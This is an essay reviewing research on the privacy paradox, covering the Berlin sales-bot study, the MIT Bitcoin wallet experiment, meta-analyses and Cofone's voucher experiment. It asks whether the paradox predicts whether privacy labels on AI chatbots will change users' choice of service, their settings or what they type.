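# Does the privacy paradox predict whether privacy labels on AI assistants will change what users do?

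## The question, the kinds of label and the behaviours they might change

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between how much people say they care about their privacy and how little they do to protect it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are a new setting for it. These consumer products are built on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. People type their symptoms, debts and family quarrels into them, and the companies that run them store what they type. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half used such chatbots and roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

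One proposed remedy is the privacy label, a short, standardised summary of what a product collects, why, how long the company keeps it and who receives it. The privacy paradox, that people who worry about privacy do little to protect it, is not enough to predict that labels will fail. Predicting that a few more facts won't move these people assumes that "doing little" is one behaviour with one cause.

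A woman who uses ChatGPT a few times a week might rate her conversations with it as sensitive if a survey asked her. She might also describe a rash to it, along with her age and the drug she takes, to get a better answer, and never have opened the privacy settings. She would not be unusual. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, in which 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive and 47% said they had discussed health with ChatGPT.

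Suppose a label now appears on the product. She might move to a different assistant, or stay and switch off training on her chats, so that later models don't learn from them. She might leave out the name of the drug. Or she might read the label and carry on as before.

### Concern, and what counts as a label

Privacy concern is a person's stated worry about how others collect and use their data. Researchers usually measure it by survey. Tran and colleagues, for instance, asked respondents to rate their agreement with the statement "I have privacy concerns about my conversations with ChatGPT" from 0 to 100. They asked separately how sensitive various kinds of information were. Sensitivity is easily confused with concern, but a patient can regard her medical file as highly sensitive without worrying about the hospital that holds it. Concern also differs from privacy behaviour, which Malki,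 Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, define as any observable action a user takes to keep their data safe.

*A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes privacy notices, which inform people about what happens to their data, from privacy controls, which let them influence it. A label that doesn't include a setting users can change is only a notice, however clear it is.

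A privacy policy is also a notice, but it is a legal document that describes how an organisation collects, processes, shares and secures personal information, and what rights users have over it. Lawyers write it to be complete. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, put the average length of policies from companies that build language models at 3,346 words. A label is less complete, but its fixed set of rows in a fixed order lets readers compare two products, as shoppers do with nutrition tables on food. Most research has been on policies. Of the 290 papers on privacy documents that Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *SoK*, 227 dealt with privacy policies and 28 with labels.

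A warning singles out one risk and urges the reader to avoid it. Google's notice for Gemini includes one: "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations." A label entry states a fact, such as "The company keeps conversations for 30 days." The two overlap somewhat, since a plain fact can alarm people, and *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) treats notices and warnings together, with better understanding and stronger persuasion both among its design goals. But a label has done what its designers wanted if it leaves the reader calm and correctly informed, whereas a warning with that result has probably failed.

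A just-in-time notice appears when data is about to be shared. *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, 2015) includes timing among the dimensions designers can vary. Besides appearing just in time, a notice can appear at setup, periodically, persistently or on demand. Campus Technology's *Research* (2016) gives the standard example of a phone app that explains its use of location when it needs it, rather than weeks earlier during installation. For an assistant, the equivalent moment is when the user is about to send a message. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a working version, a panel that flags sensitive details while people use a chatbot.

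A consent prompt goes further and stops the user from continuing until she answers. Schaub (2019) calls this kind of control "blocking". A non-blocking control appears beside the notice and lets her ignore it, while a decoupled control is somewhere else, typically in a settings menu. This difference matters a great deal when interpreting evidence. If a company replaces a buried switch with a screen that requires a yes or no, many more people will make a choice, and some of them will say no. That would show the effect of forcing a decision, but not that the wording on the screen had informed anyone.

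The same sentence about training could appear on a label in an app store, in a pop-up above the text box, or on a screen the user cannot dismiss. Studies of "privacy notices" cover all of these, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

### What a label for an assistant would contain

Food labels have no row for whether a product learns from its customers, and older schemes for classifying privacy policies had no category for it either. Tao and colleagues started from a widely used scheme for website policies and had to add a category for model training, which covers where the training data comes from, whether the company removes identities first and whether users can refuse. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared 28 documents from six US developers on training, retention, human review and data sharing, among other headings.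 Those headings, plus a separate row for advertising, make a reasonable first draft of a label for AI assistants.

| Row | What the company would have to state | What a user could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training use | Whether it trains models on conversations, and whether users can refuse | Switch that use off |
| Retention | How long it keeps a conversation, including after the user deletes it | Delete old chats, or use a temporary mode |
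| Human review | Whether employees or contractors read conversations, and what identifying details they see | Leave out names and account numbers |
| Third parties | Which outside organisations receive the text, and what triggers the transfer | Disconnect outside services |
| Advertising | Whether conversations affect the advertisements a user sees | Pick an assistant that keeps the two apart |

Filling in a label's rows is harder than shortening a privacy policy. King and colleagues often had to use the code "Not Specified" because a company's documents gave no answer or an ambiguous one. A label with compulsory rows doesn't allow that, so the company has to commit to an answer.

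Some answers also don't fit in a single cell. A company may keep most chats for one period and the chats that reviewers have read for a longer one, in which case a single number under "retention" would mislead the users whose chats were reviewed. "Third parties" is also ambiguous. On a website, the phrase usually suggests advertisers and analytics firms. With an assistant, it can also mean a plug-in that the user sends a request to, and Tao and colleagues point out that Google's notice for Gemini counts the people who read and annotate chats as third parties. Two honest companies could therefore fill in that row differently even if they share data in the same way.

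Still, even a crude label would answer questions that users now ask each other. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts about mental health, quotes someone wondering whether everything they type is "stored somewhere in its system", a question the label's retention row would answer.

### Three behaviours

Choosing a service means deciding whether to use an AI assistant at all and, if so, which one. *A Design Space for Privacy Choices* (Feng, Yao and Sadeh, 2021) limits its framework to the controls that a digital system offers, but notes that people also protect themselves outside the system, for example by refusing to shop at an Amazon Go store because of the data it gathers. Settings pages don't record that kind of decision, and surveys of chatbot users leave out people who stayed away over privacy. Some people who do use assistants choose between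 them by topic. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, had these conversations almost exclusively with Claude because she preferred Anthropic's data protections to OpenAI's.

Changing settings means altering what the company does with conversations while still using its product. The clearest example is opting out of training. Temporary chats, which some of the same interviewees used, also count, although a user has to remember to start one each time.

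The third behaviour is deciding what to type. People can withhold a detail, make it less specific or disguise it. One woman quoted in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) asked the chatbot to treat her mental health troubles as those of a fictional character. Practical advice tends to focus on settings and typing. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) passed on tips from Jennifer King, the lead researcher on the study of six developers. She suggested redacting sensitive files before uploading them, using temporary chats, opting out of training where possible, and reviewing policies regularly, paying attention to the settings. The tips did not cover which assistant to use.

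A label could easily change one of these behaviours without changing the others, because it has to meet different conditions to affect each one. To influence which service people choose, it has to reach them before they have settled on one, and its entries have to differ between products. If five assistants carry near-identical labels, a careful reader gets accurate information but no reason to switch. Switching would also mean giving up her saved conversations and the habits she has built up.

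Identical labels could still lead a user to the settings, because she only needs to know that a switch exists and where to find it. Using the switch takes a minute and has a lasting effect. Under an opt-out default, where the company uses her data unless she switches that use off, doing nothing also has a lasting effect.

In theory, what users type is the hardest behaviour for a label to change. They decide what to reveal with every message, usually while thinking about something else, and withholding information makes the answer worse right away. For example, an assistant gives worse advice about a rash if the user doesn't mention which drug she takes. A label read at sign-up has little effect months later, whereas a just-in-time notice at least appears when the user is deciding what to type. The behaviours may even move in opposite directions, as when someone opts out of training and then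 feels free to type more.

Labels may change what people tell an AI assistant even if they don't change how many people download it. Similarly, even if the privacy paradox holds for privacy settings, and people who say they worry about privacy rarely use them, those people may still be careful about what they type.

### Telling whether a label changed anything

Researchers measure these behaviours in ways that differ a good deal in how much they can prove.

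Intended behaviour is what people say they would do. In a typical item from *LLMs for health* (2026), participants imagined a situation and rated how likely they would be to want to share things such as their medical data with a health chatbot, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The method is cheap and lets researchers test a label that no company has yet adopted. But nothing is at stake in the answer, because participants are not seeking help for a real health problem or sharing their data with the chatbot.

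Self-reported behaviour is what people say they have done. Malki and colleagues asked 211 UK users which protective actions they had taken, from a list that included reading privacy policies and opting out of model training. They kept the word "privacy" out of the study's title, description and screening questions to avoid attracting unusually worried people or prompting others to sound careful. This helps with who takes part, but participants can still misremember. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a different kind of label, one that identified a chatbot as AI. Of the participants who saw it, 97.8% later remembered it, but 29.5% of the control group, who saw no label, also said they had seen one.

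Observed behaviour is what people did, as recorded by some means other than their memory, such as an installation, a changed setting or the text of a message. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), for example, counted the health information in 179,057 logs of ChatGPT conversations. It is hard to find better evidence of what people type, but logs don't show what people decided to leave out, so a log with no drug name in it might come from a cautious user or from one who takes no drugs.

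Even perfect observation of users does not show that a label changed their behaviour. If people who read the label opt out of training twice as often as people who skip it, the readers were probably more worried to begin with, and many would have opted out anyway. A randomised experiment removes this problem by letting chance decide who sees the label. With enough participants, the two groups will be nearly alike in how worried they are and in every other respect, measured or not, so a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the label. This method suits questions about what people type and which settings they choose, because a researcher can show a notice to half the participants and withhold it from the rest. It is less suited to studying which service people choose, because a shopper paid to pick between two unfamiliar apps in a laboratory has no saved conversations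 to lose and no friends already using one of them.

When a regulator or an app store imposes labels on a whole market, users are not randomly assigned to see them. Researchers can instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of users who opt out of training rises from 7% to 12% on an assistant that adopts a label, and from 8% to 11% over the same months on one that does not. Researchers would subtract the three-point rise on the unlabelled assistant, perhaps caused by a news story about leaked chats, from the five-point rise on the labelled one, and estimate the label's effect at two percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would put it at five.

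The subtraction works only if the figures for both assistants would have moved in step without the label. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier months, but they cannot observe what the figures would have been without the label in the months after it appeared. The method also does not remove a shock that affects only the labelled product, and such shocks are likely with assistants. Tao and colleagues found that product releases and regulatory action are the main drivers of changes to these companies' privacy policies. If labels follow the same schedule, a new label may well arrive in the same week as a new memory feature or a regulator's fine, and researchers will not be able to separate their effects in that week's figures.

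## What the privacy paradox claims and how large the gap is

How much a privacy label could change what users do depends partly on how large the gap is between their privacy concerns and their behaviour when there is no label. Researchers have debated the size of that gap for 25 years, and one of the experiments that started the debate used a chatbot.

### Where the claim came from

In December 2000, 206 people, nearly all students, came to a computer laboratory at Humboldt University in Berlin to shop for a compact camera or a winter jacket. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt first asked them what kinds of personal information they would reveal on the internet (*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, 2001). The shoppers then used Luci, an animated sales bot with 56 multiple-choice questions, each with a "no answer" button. Some questions were about the product, such as how strong a zoom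 the shopper wanted, and others were about the shoppers themselves, including how photogenic or conceited they thought they were.

The shoppers answered about 86% of the questions. Spiekermann and colleagues classed 30% of the 171 people they analysed as "privacy fundamentalists", who were reluctant to reveal their identity or interests. Even this group's answer rate was only ten percentage points lower than that of the least concerned group. The researchers concluded that most participants had not acted on the preferences they reported.

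Another result from the same shoppers doesn't fit that conclusion well. Before the questions began, a page invited them to enter their home address without giving a reason. Among the least concerned shoppers, 64% entered one, compared with 26% of the fundamentalists. So the two groups behaved very differently when the request had no obvious purpose, but the difference was much smaller during a conversation that was helping them choose a camera. The researchers had also told participants that the search engine needed truthful answers to work properly. And most of Luci's questions weren't especially intrusive. In a pilot study, raters judged about a third of the camera questions and 39% of the jacket questions to be relatively illegitimate.

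Each shopper had signed one of two printed privacy statements beforehand. One listed the shopper's rights under European law, and the other warned that the data would go to an anonymous organisation for unknown purposes. Shoppers who signed the warning told Luci about as much as those who signed the list of rights.

*Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), a review of the field, credits the term "privacy paradox" to Brown in 2001 and to Norberg and colleagues in 2007. Barnes had used it in the title of a 2006 article about social networks. These writers did not all describe the same gap. Brown found that people would let online retailers track them for financial gain, according to *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026). Norberg and colleagues compared what people intended to reveal with what they then revealed. Barnes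 wrote about teenagers who posted personal details online and were surprised when their parents read them. Those teenagers had misjudged their audience, which is a different problem from knowing who is watching and not acting on it.

### A strong version and a weak one

In the strong version of the paradox, concern is unrelated to behaviour, so you can't predict what people will do from how worried they are. In the weak version, the two are related, but less closely than you would expect from how strongly people express their concern. The home addresses in Berlin count against the strong version, while the answers to Luci are compatible with the weak one.

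Both versions differ from the everyday observation that most people worry and most people do little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of relaxed users and 85% of worried users leave an assistant's training setting switched on. Concern then predicts behaviour, so the strong version is false, yet most worried users have done nothing. Most of the research reports correlations, which measure whether people who worry more also do more, but not how much worried or relaxed people do. For someone designing a label, the share of worried people who have yet to act may be more useful than the correlation.

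### The Bitcoin experiment at MIT

In autumn 2014, a student club at MIT offered each of the 4,494 undergraduates $100 in Bitcoin. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) used the giveaway to observe privacy decisions outside a laboratory. The 3,108 students who signed up for a digital wallet first rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was whether their peers, the wallet company or the government could track their transactions. The sign-up process then varied at random in three ways related to privacy.

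The form asked every student for the email addresses of five friends. As one variation, a random half also got an extra question, which offered a free pizza if they named three friends to share it with. Athey and colleagues counted the students who gave only invalid addresses, reasoning that these students wanted to protect their friends' privacy. Among students who got both questions, about 5% gave only invalid addresses without the pizza offer, and 2.5% did so with it. Students who had rated privacy as important responded to the offer the same way as everyone else.

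The share halved, but it was small to begin with. About 95% of the students gave at least one valid address without a reward, so the pizza changed the behaviour of fewer than three students in a hundred. The two questions also differed in other ways, since one asked for five names in connection with a directory of Bitcoin users and the other asked for three in connection with dinner. The researchers could check the addresses in MIT's online directory, so students who gave them mainly revealed who their friends were.

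The wallets are a better parallel to AI assistants, because students had to choose one service from several. The form listed four wallets in random order, none of which kept transactions private from everyone. Bank-like wallets hid transactions from the public but let the company behind the wallet, and possibly the government, see them. An open-source wallet called Electrum needed no company in the middle but recorded each transaction on a public ledger under a pseudonym. When a bank-like wallet was at the top of the list, 78% of students chose it, compared with 65% when it was further down. For Electrum, the figures were 12% and 8%.

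Half of the students saw only names, logos and short descriptions. The others also saw a table that compared the wallets on security, ease of converting Bitcoin into dollars, and privacy from the public, the company and the government. This table closely resembled a privacy label. The regression results of Athey and colleagues imply that the following shares of students chose a wallet that was best at hiding transactions from each audience.

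| Audience | No comparison table, best wallet first | No comparison table, best wallet lower | Comparison table, best wallet first | Comparison table, best wallet lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 73% | 56% | 82% | 74% |
| The wallet company | 38% | 19% | 19% | 12% |
| The government | 9% | 7% | 15% | 9% |

The order of the list still influenced students who saw the comparison. But for privacy from the public and from the company, the comparison cut the effect of order from about 18 percentage points to about 8. Athey and colleagues say this diluted the effect by a small amount, which understates a drop of more than half.

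The comparison also led more students to choose wallets that hid their transactions from the public, and fewer to choose wallets that hid them from the company. It's impossible to tell how much of this change was due to the privacy columns, since the same table showed which wallets were convenient. Still, clear information led many students to choose wallets that gave a company more of their data. A label for AI assistants could likewise change which service people choose without leading them to the one that collects the least data.

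The students' ratings did not predict any of this. Those who had said they valued privacy from a particular audience were no more likely than others to pick the wallet that protected them from it, and the margins of error allow a difference of only a few percentage points. This is good evidence for the strong version of the paradox. Its main weakness is that the analysis pools both halves of the sample, including students who saw only a logo and a short description and may not have known which wallet matched their preferences.

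In the last variation, every student read a description of PGP, an encryption program that scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Half also read a passage about how it keeps out "prying eyes". PGP protected only the message in which a student sent in a wallet address, not later transactions. Yet students who had read the passage protected themselves slightly less afterwards. The share who disguised their transactions by mixing them with other people's fell by about one percentage point from 2.3%, and the share who kept their wallet separate from their bank account fell by about three points from 88%. There was no clear change in whether students withheld their phone number or address from the wallet company. The two clearer results pass only a lenient statistical test, under which chance alone would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten. The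 findings are therefore at most "suggestive", the word Athey and colleagues use.

The 2017 paper offers two opposite readings of its results. If surveys reveal what people want, then small obstacles and rewards lead them to act against it, and they need more protection than notices can give. If choices reveal what people want, then people exaggerate their concern in surveys, where they give up nothing by expressing it, and policy should not rely on those surveys. The effect of list order counts against the second reading, because a student whose choice depends on which wallet was listed first hasn't revealed a settled preference.

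*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, concludes more firmly that notice and choice are "unlikely to be effective", because more information about privacy trade-offs did not stop students from going against their stated preferences. This is compatible with the large shifts in the table above, because the information changed what students chose without bringing their choices closer to what they had said they wanted.

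### What the pooled studies show

MIT undergraduates given free Bitcoin are an unusual group, so meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are a useful check. *Online Privacy Concerns and Privacy Management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) pooled 166 studies from 34 countries with 75,269 participants. People with more concern were less likely to use online services or share information, and more likely to take protective measures. But concern did not predict whether people used social networks. Unlike a social network, an assistant is useful without one's friends on it, so the result for online services is probably the better guide to how people choose an assistant.

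*Does the privacy paradox exist?* (Dienlin and Sun, 2021) reports a pooled correlation of −0.13 between privacy concern and information sharing, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.07. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring this one shows that differences in concern account for under 2% of the variation in how much people share. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 46% of the more worried half of people would be in the heavier-sharing half, compared with about 54% of the less worried half. A company with millions of users could easily detect that difference, but it would be nearly useless for predicting what a particular user will type.

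Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users*, which covered 104 studies with 42,256 participants. They found that privacy concern reduced people's intention to share information but had no significant effect on how much they shared, and took this as confirmation of the paradox. Dienlin and Sun disputed both the calculation and the reasoning in a reply.

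Yu and colleagues built a statistical model in which concern and perceived risk influence intention, and intention influences behaviour. They left out a direct path from concern to behaviour because a version that included it seemed to fit the data much worse. Dienlin and Sun point out that this can't be right, because the larger version contained every possible path, and such a model fits its data perfectly by construction. When they reran the larger version, it fit perfectly.

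The direct arrow from concern to sharing was also the wrong thing to test, because concern can reduce sharing indirectly, by leading people to intend to share less. The correlation between concern and sharing measures the overall relation. In Yu and colleagues' table it is −0.063, with a confidence interval from −0.120 to −0.005. That is small but statistically significant, so by their own test they should have rejected the paradox. Perceived risk, meaning how likely people think it is that sharing will harm them, had a stronger correlation with sharing, at −0.165.

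A correlation of −0.063 can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. In the crowd described above, it would mean that 48% of the more worried half were among the heavier sharers, compared with 52% of the less worried half. Dienlin and Sun therefore suggest deciding in advance on the smallest correlation that would matter, and use 0.05 as an illustration. The whole interval from Baruh and colleagues lies beyond that threshold, which counts against the paradox. The interval from Yu and colleagues falls on both sides of it. Their data rule out the possibility that worried people share more, but don't show whether they share less by an amount that matters.

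Dienlin and Sun also report two Bayesian comparisons, which measure how well rival hypotheses account for the same data. In the first, Yu and colleagues' data are about four times as likely if the true correlation is around −0.10 as if it is zero. The second favours a correlation stronger than −0.05 by more than seven to one, but that looks too high, because an estimate of −0.063 with such a wide interval implies odds closer to two to one. Dienlin discloses that most of his own studies have found evidence against the paradox, but this does not change the fact that the model has errors.

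Whether the meta-analyses support the paradox depends on the cut-off chosen. With a cut-off of 0.05, the larger meta-analysis refutes it. Someone who expected concern to be a major influence on behaviour might have set the cut-off at 0.2, and both meta-analyses would then support the weak version. The researchers disagree more about how strong the relation must be for people's behaviour to stop being puzzling than about the data.

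Both meta-analyses also give a reason to distrust studies of intentions. Baruh and colleagues found that concern was about as closely related to intentions as to behaviour, except for sharing information, which is also where Yu and colleagues found their gap. An experiment that asks people what they would type into a chatbot after reading a label therefore measures intentions where they are the least reliable guide to behaviour.

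*Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a newer synthesis of 305 papers from three decades, identifies 24 factors that may cause concern, seven that may result from it, and six that researchers have treated as causes in some papers and consequences in others. Any of these correlations may therefore not be an effect of concern. Worried people may change their settings, but going through settings may also give people things to worry about. Wang and colleagues describe a survey that partly addresses this problem by questioning the same people three times. People who had become more concerned also shared less than before, so cautious personalities alone don't explain the relation.

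*Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy* pools 79 studies from 2016 to 2025, with 51,086 respondents. Users who trusted a service were the most likely to use it and to disclose personal information. Privacy concern and a feeling of control were instead associated with deliberate steps to protect privacy. If the same holds for AI assistants, a label that only made users more worried would be more likely to make them change their privacy settings than switch to another company.

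Research on voice assistants, perhaps the technology most similar to AI chatbots in this literature, has produced similar results. Wang and colleagues review one study that found no significant relation between concern and the intention to adopt a voice assistant, and another that found that more concerned users did not reveal less to their assistants. But in a study of smart speakers, more concerned owners were more likely to delete recordings and to switch the device off during private conversations. The two null results don't show that no relation exists, which is the same weakness that Dienlin and Sun identified in Yu and colleagues' argument.

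### How much depends on the wording of the question

Researchers studying the paradox have often asked people a general question, such as how concerned they are about their online privacy, and then used the answer to predict a specific behaviour, such as whether they post under their real name. Psychologists have long advised against this. Under the principle of compatibility, a measure of attitude should refer to the same action, target, context and time as the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

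In 2023 Philipp Masur used a specification curve analysis to test how much researchers' choices affect the results, running the same data through many defensible combinations of measures and statistical models. The choice of questions used to measure privacy concern mattered most, accounting for about 55% of the variation between estimates, according to *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). Questions about a specific worry, such as companies using what people had revealed to personalise content, predicted sharing better than questions about a general unease at being recorded.

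Peng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 119 studies of how people weigh the costs and benefits of sharing. Of the studies that found no significant relation between perceived costs and sharing, 66% had measured the two on different dimensions, for example by comparing worry about other people with the release of data to a company. The figure was 32% among studies that did find a relation. This supports Masur's point, though about a third of the studies with null results had measured costs and sharing on the same dimensions.

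There is also a limit to what matching can prove, because as a question gets closer to the behaviour, it begins to measure the decision itself. If you asked someone whether she is worried about telling this chatbot the name of her medication today, her answer would predict very well whether she tells it. But that is close to asking whether she plans to, so a strong correlation would be little evidence of whether a general concern for privacy guides what people do.

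Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,398 US adults who use social media, asking separately about privacy from other users and privacy from companies, governments and other institutions. Concern about other users predicted steps such as restricting who could see a post (standardised coefficient 0.22), and concern about institutions predicted steps such as avoiding posts that could attract the attention of the police (0.24). Standardised coefficients are on roughly the same scale as correlations. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of a privacy paradox for either audience, and attributed this partly to matching the questions with the behaviour.

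The study's correlations suggest that matching concerns to protective steps contributed little, because mismatched pairs correlated almost as strongly as matched ones. Concern about institutions had a correlation of 0.25 with steps against institutions and 0.21 with steps against other users. Concern about other users had a correlation of 0.21 with steps against other users and 0.22 with steps against institutions. The clear result more likely came from measuring a wide range of protective behaviour, which Baruh and colleagues had already found to go with concern. Participants also reported their worries and their behaviour in the same survey, where people who want to appear consistent can easily do so.

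Concern about institutions averaged 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little above the midpoint. The frequency of protective steps against them averaged about 2.5 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). More worried people took these steps more often, which contradicts the strong version of the paradox in this study. But people in general didn't take them very often, which is consistent with the everyday observation that people worry about privacy and do little to protect it.

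What people type into an AI assistant goes to a company first, and usually no friends or relatives are watching. Findings about teenagers hiding posts from their parents are therefore a poor guide to how people will behave with assistants, and evidence about how people keep information private from institutions deserves more weight.

### Is the paradox a myth?

The legal scholar Daniel Solove goes further than the critics of questionnaires and argues that the paradox is a myth, because attitudes and behaviour measure different things. Merlo (2025), in *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox*, quotes his claim that "behavior involves choices about risk in specific contexts", whereas attitudes express how much people value privacy across many contexts. A man may care a great deal about privacy, say so in a survey, and still tell an assistant about his debts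 because he wants the advice and thinks this one conversation is unlikely to harm him. On Solove's view, this is not a contradiction, and the conversation is no evidence that his survey answer was insincere.

If Solove is right, specific worries should predict specific behaviour better than general ones do. Masur's results fit that prediction, and so does the Berlin experiment. Spiekermann and colleagues had separated shoppers who mainly worried about revealing their identity from shoppers who mainly worried about companies building a profile of them. Only 24% of the identity group left a home address, compared with 36% of the profiling group. But the identity group revealed more to Luci, whose questions were about tastes and habits. In that group, 97% were in the highest of three bands for how much they revealed, compared with 78% of the profiling group. Each group was more careful than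 the other with the information it had said it worried about, although most of the profiling group still answered nearly all of Luci's questions.

The MIT experiment is harder for Solove to explain. The students rated how much it mattered that a particular audience could track their transactions with a digital wallet, not how much they valued privacy in general, and they chose a wallet during the same sign-up. The context was as specific as a researcher could reasonably make it, yet the ratings didn't predict the choices. Solove could answer that a student might sincerely want privacy from both the public and the company when no wallet offered both. That could explain why the ratings failed to predict the choices, but not why so many choices depended on the order of a list, which changed neither the risks nor the context.

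Defenders of the argument could also use it to explain any result. No two situations are quite alike, so they can put any mismatch between concern and behaviour down to a difference in context. To make useful predictions, they would have to specify beforehand which differences matter.

Solove's argument is strongest against the common inference from behaviour to values, such as concluding that people don't mind who reads their health information because they share it with chatbots. But it weakens the inference from values to behaviour just as much. If the pessimism about AI and personal information that the Pew survey found is a general attitude, it is poor evidence that people would act on a label about one product. Their actions would depend on how they judge that product's risk, and they may have very little information to judge it by. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), which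 reports an online field experiment, attributes seemingly paradoxical decisions to this uncertainty about risk.

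## Why conduct departs from concern, and what each explanation predicts about labels

The privacy paradox often appears as a premise in arguments about policy. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, quotes several scholars who treat behaviour as the true measure of how much people value privacy. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in 2002 that "consumers' stated privacy concerns diverge from what consumers do", and concluded that companies should take their cue from the behaviour. Omri Ben-Shahar, also a law professor, pointed out that people would pay at most a few dollars to stop apps from harvesting their data, and saw no proven need for regulation. Applied to privacy labels, the argument goes like this:

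1. People say they care about their privacy.
2. They do little to protect it.
3. So their concern is weak, or has no influence on what they do.
4. So telling them more about how a company uses their data won't change what they do.

The two opening observations are fair summaries of most surveys, but inaction doesn't by itself show weak concern. What people do depends on how much they would mind a harm, but also on how likely they think it is, what they gain by sharing, and whether they think holding back would help. A woman who would be mortified if a stranger read her chats, but who believes that nobody can, will type the same things as a woman who wouldn't mind. A label that mentions human reviewers would matter a great deal to the first woman and not at all to the second.

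Information about privacy can still affect what people do when their concern is weak, because a weak concern can change a decision when sharing brings only a small benefit. Such information would be useless only if concern had no influence on behaviour at all, and the pooled studies count against that because they find a small relation between the two.

The privacy paradox is the finding that, given whatever information people happen to have, those who are more concerned about privacy are about as likely as others to type sensitive details into an assistant. A label changes the information people have, and the correlation between concern and behaviour doesn't show how much disclosure would change in response.

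A label can change what users do even when their concern about privacy did not previously predict their behaviour. Suppose that 500 worried users and 500 relaxed ones all wrongly believe that no employee ever reads their conversations. In each group, 450 describe their symptoms to the assistant, and the other 50 have none to describe. The correlation between concern and sharing is therefore zero. Then a label reveals that employees read some conversations, and 200 of the worried users stop describing their symptoms. The label has changed the behaviour of a fifth of all users, and concern now predicts sharing fairly well.

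In the other case, everyone already knows about the employees. Only 150 of the 500 worried users describe their symptoms, compared with 450 of the 500 relaxed ones. The correlation between worry and disclosure is −0.61, far stronger than any in the meta-analyses, so there is no paradox to explain. But the label changes nothing, because everyone already knows the information on it.

The MIT Bitcoin experiment resembles the case in which everyone is ignorant. Students' privacy ratings didn't predict which wallet they chose, but a comparison table that included privacy led many of them to choose a different one.

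You therefore need to know why people don't act on their privacy concerns before you can use the paradox to predict the effect of labels. The literature contains at least five explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

### Missing information

People may do nothing because they don't know there is anything to act on. Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* gives the example of someone who uses a fertility app without realising that US health privacy law doesn't stop the app from selling her data. In a 2005 survey that Solove cites, 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies. Anyone who believes this has little reason to read the policy.

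The most telling evidence comes from correcting such mistakes. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban studied people surveys classify as "privacy pragmatists", who are supposedly willing to trade their data for a good enough offer. These people were more likely than "privacy fundamentalists" to believe in legal protections that did not exist. Solove reports that when they learned the protections were missing, their decisions moved closer to those of the fundamentalists. Their apparent willingness to trade their data was therefore partly due to a false belief about the law.

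The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone develops this explanation furthest, in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*. He argues that people face ambiguity, where they don't know how likely a harm is, rather than risk, where they know the odds. Ambiguity can make sensible people look impulsive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm offers a woman $100 today or $130 in a year. She thinks the firm is equally likely to be sound and certain to pay, or shaky, with a 50% chance of collapsing each year. Her chance of getting the $130 is 75%, which makes the later payment worth $97.50 to her, so she takes the $100.

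If the firm delays both payments by a year, the $100 is worth $75 to her, and the $130, which she has a 62.5% chance of getting, is worth $81.25. She now prefers to wait for the larger sum. Her preference changes because a firm that survives the first year is more likely to be sound, so the second year of waiting worries her less. She has only calculated expected values, though psychologists often read this kind of reversal as a weakness for immediate rewards.

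Someone who means to be careful with her data but gives it away might be yielding to temptation, or might be responding reasonably to a danger she can't estimate. Cofone tried to separate these possibilities with an experiment. He offered 357 people in the United States a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website. Waiting cost one randomly chosen group a dollar, and choosing at once cost another group a dollar. Someone who fears temptation should pay to choose the private voucher at once, while someone who lacks information should pay to wait for the details.

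| Group | Private voucher at once | Public voucher at once | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, mainly because the share of people who waited to choose rose by 39 percentage points when choosing at once cost a dollar, and fell by only 7 when waiting cost a dollar. But even people who didn't care about keeping their options open had a reason to wait when it earned them an extra dollar, and the share who waited started at 22%, so it had much less room to fall than to rise. It is fairer to compare the 14% who gave up a dollar to keep their options open with the 10% who gave up a dollar to secure the private voucher. With about 120 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

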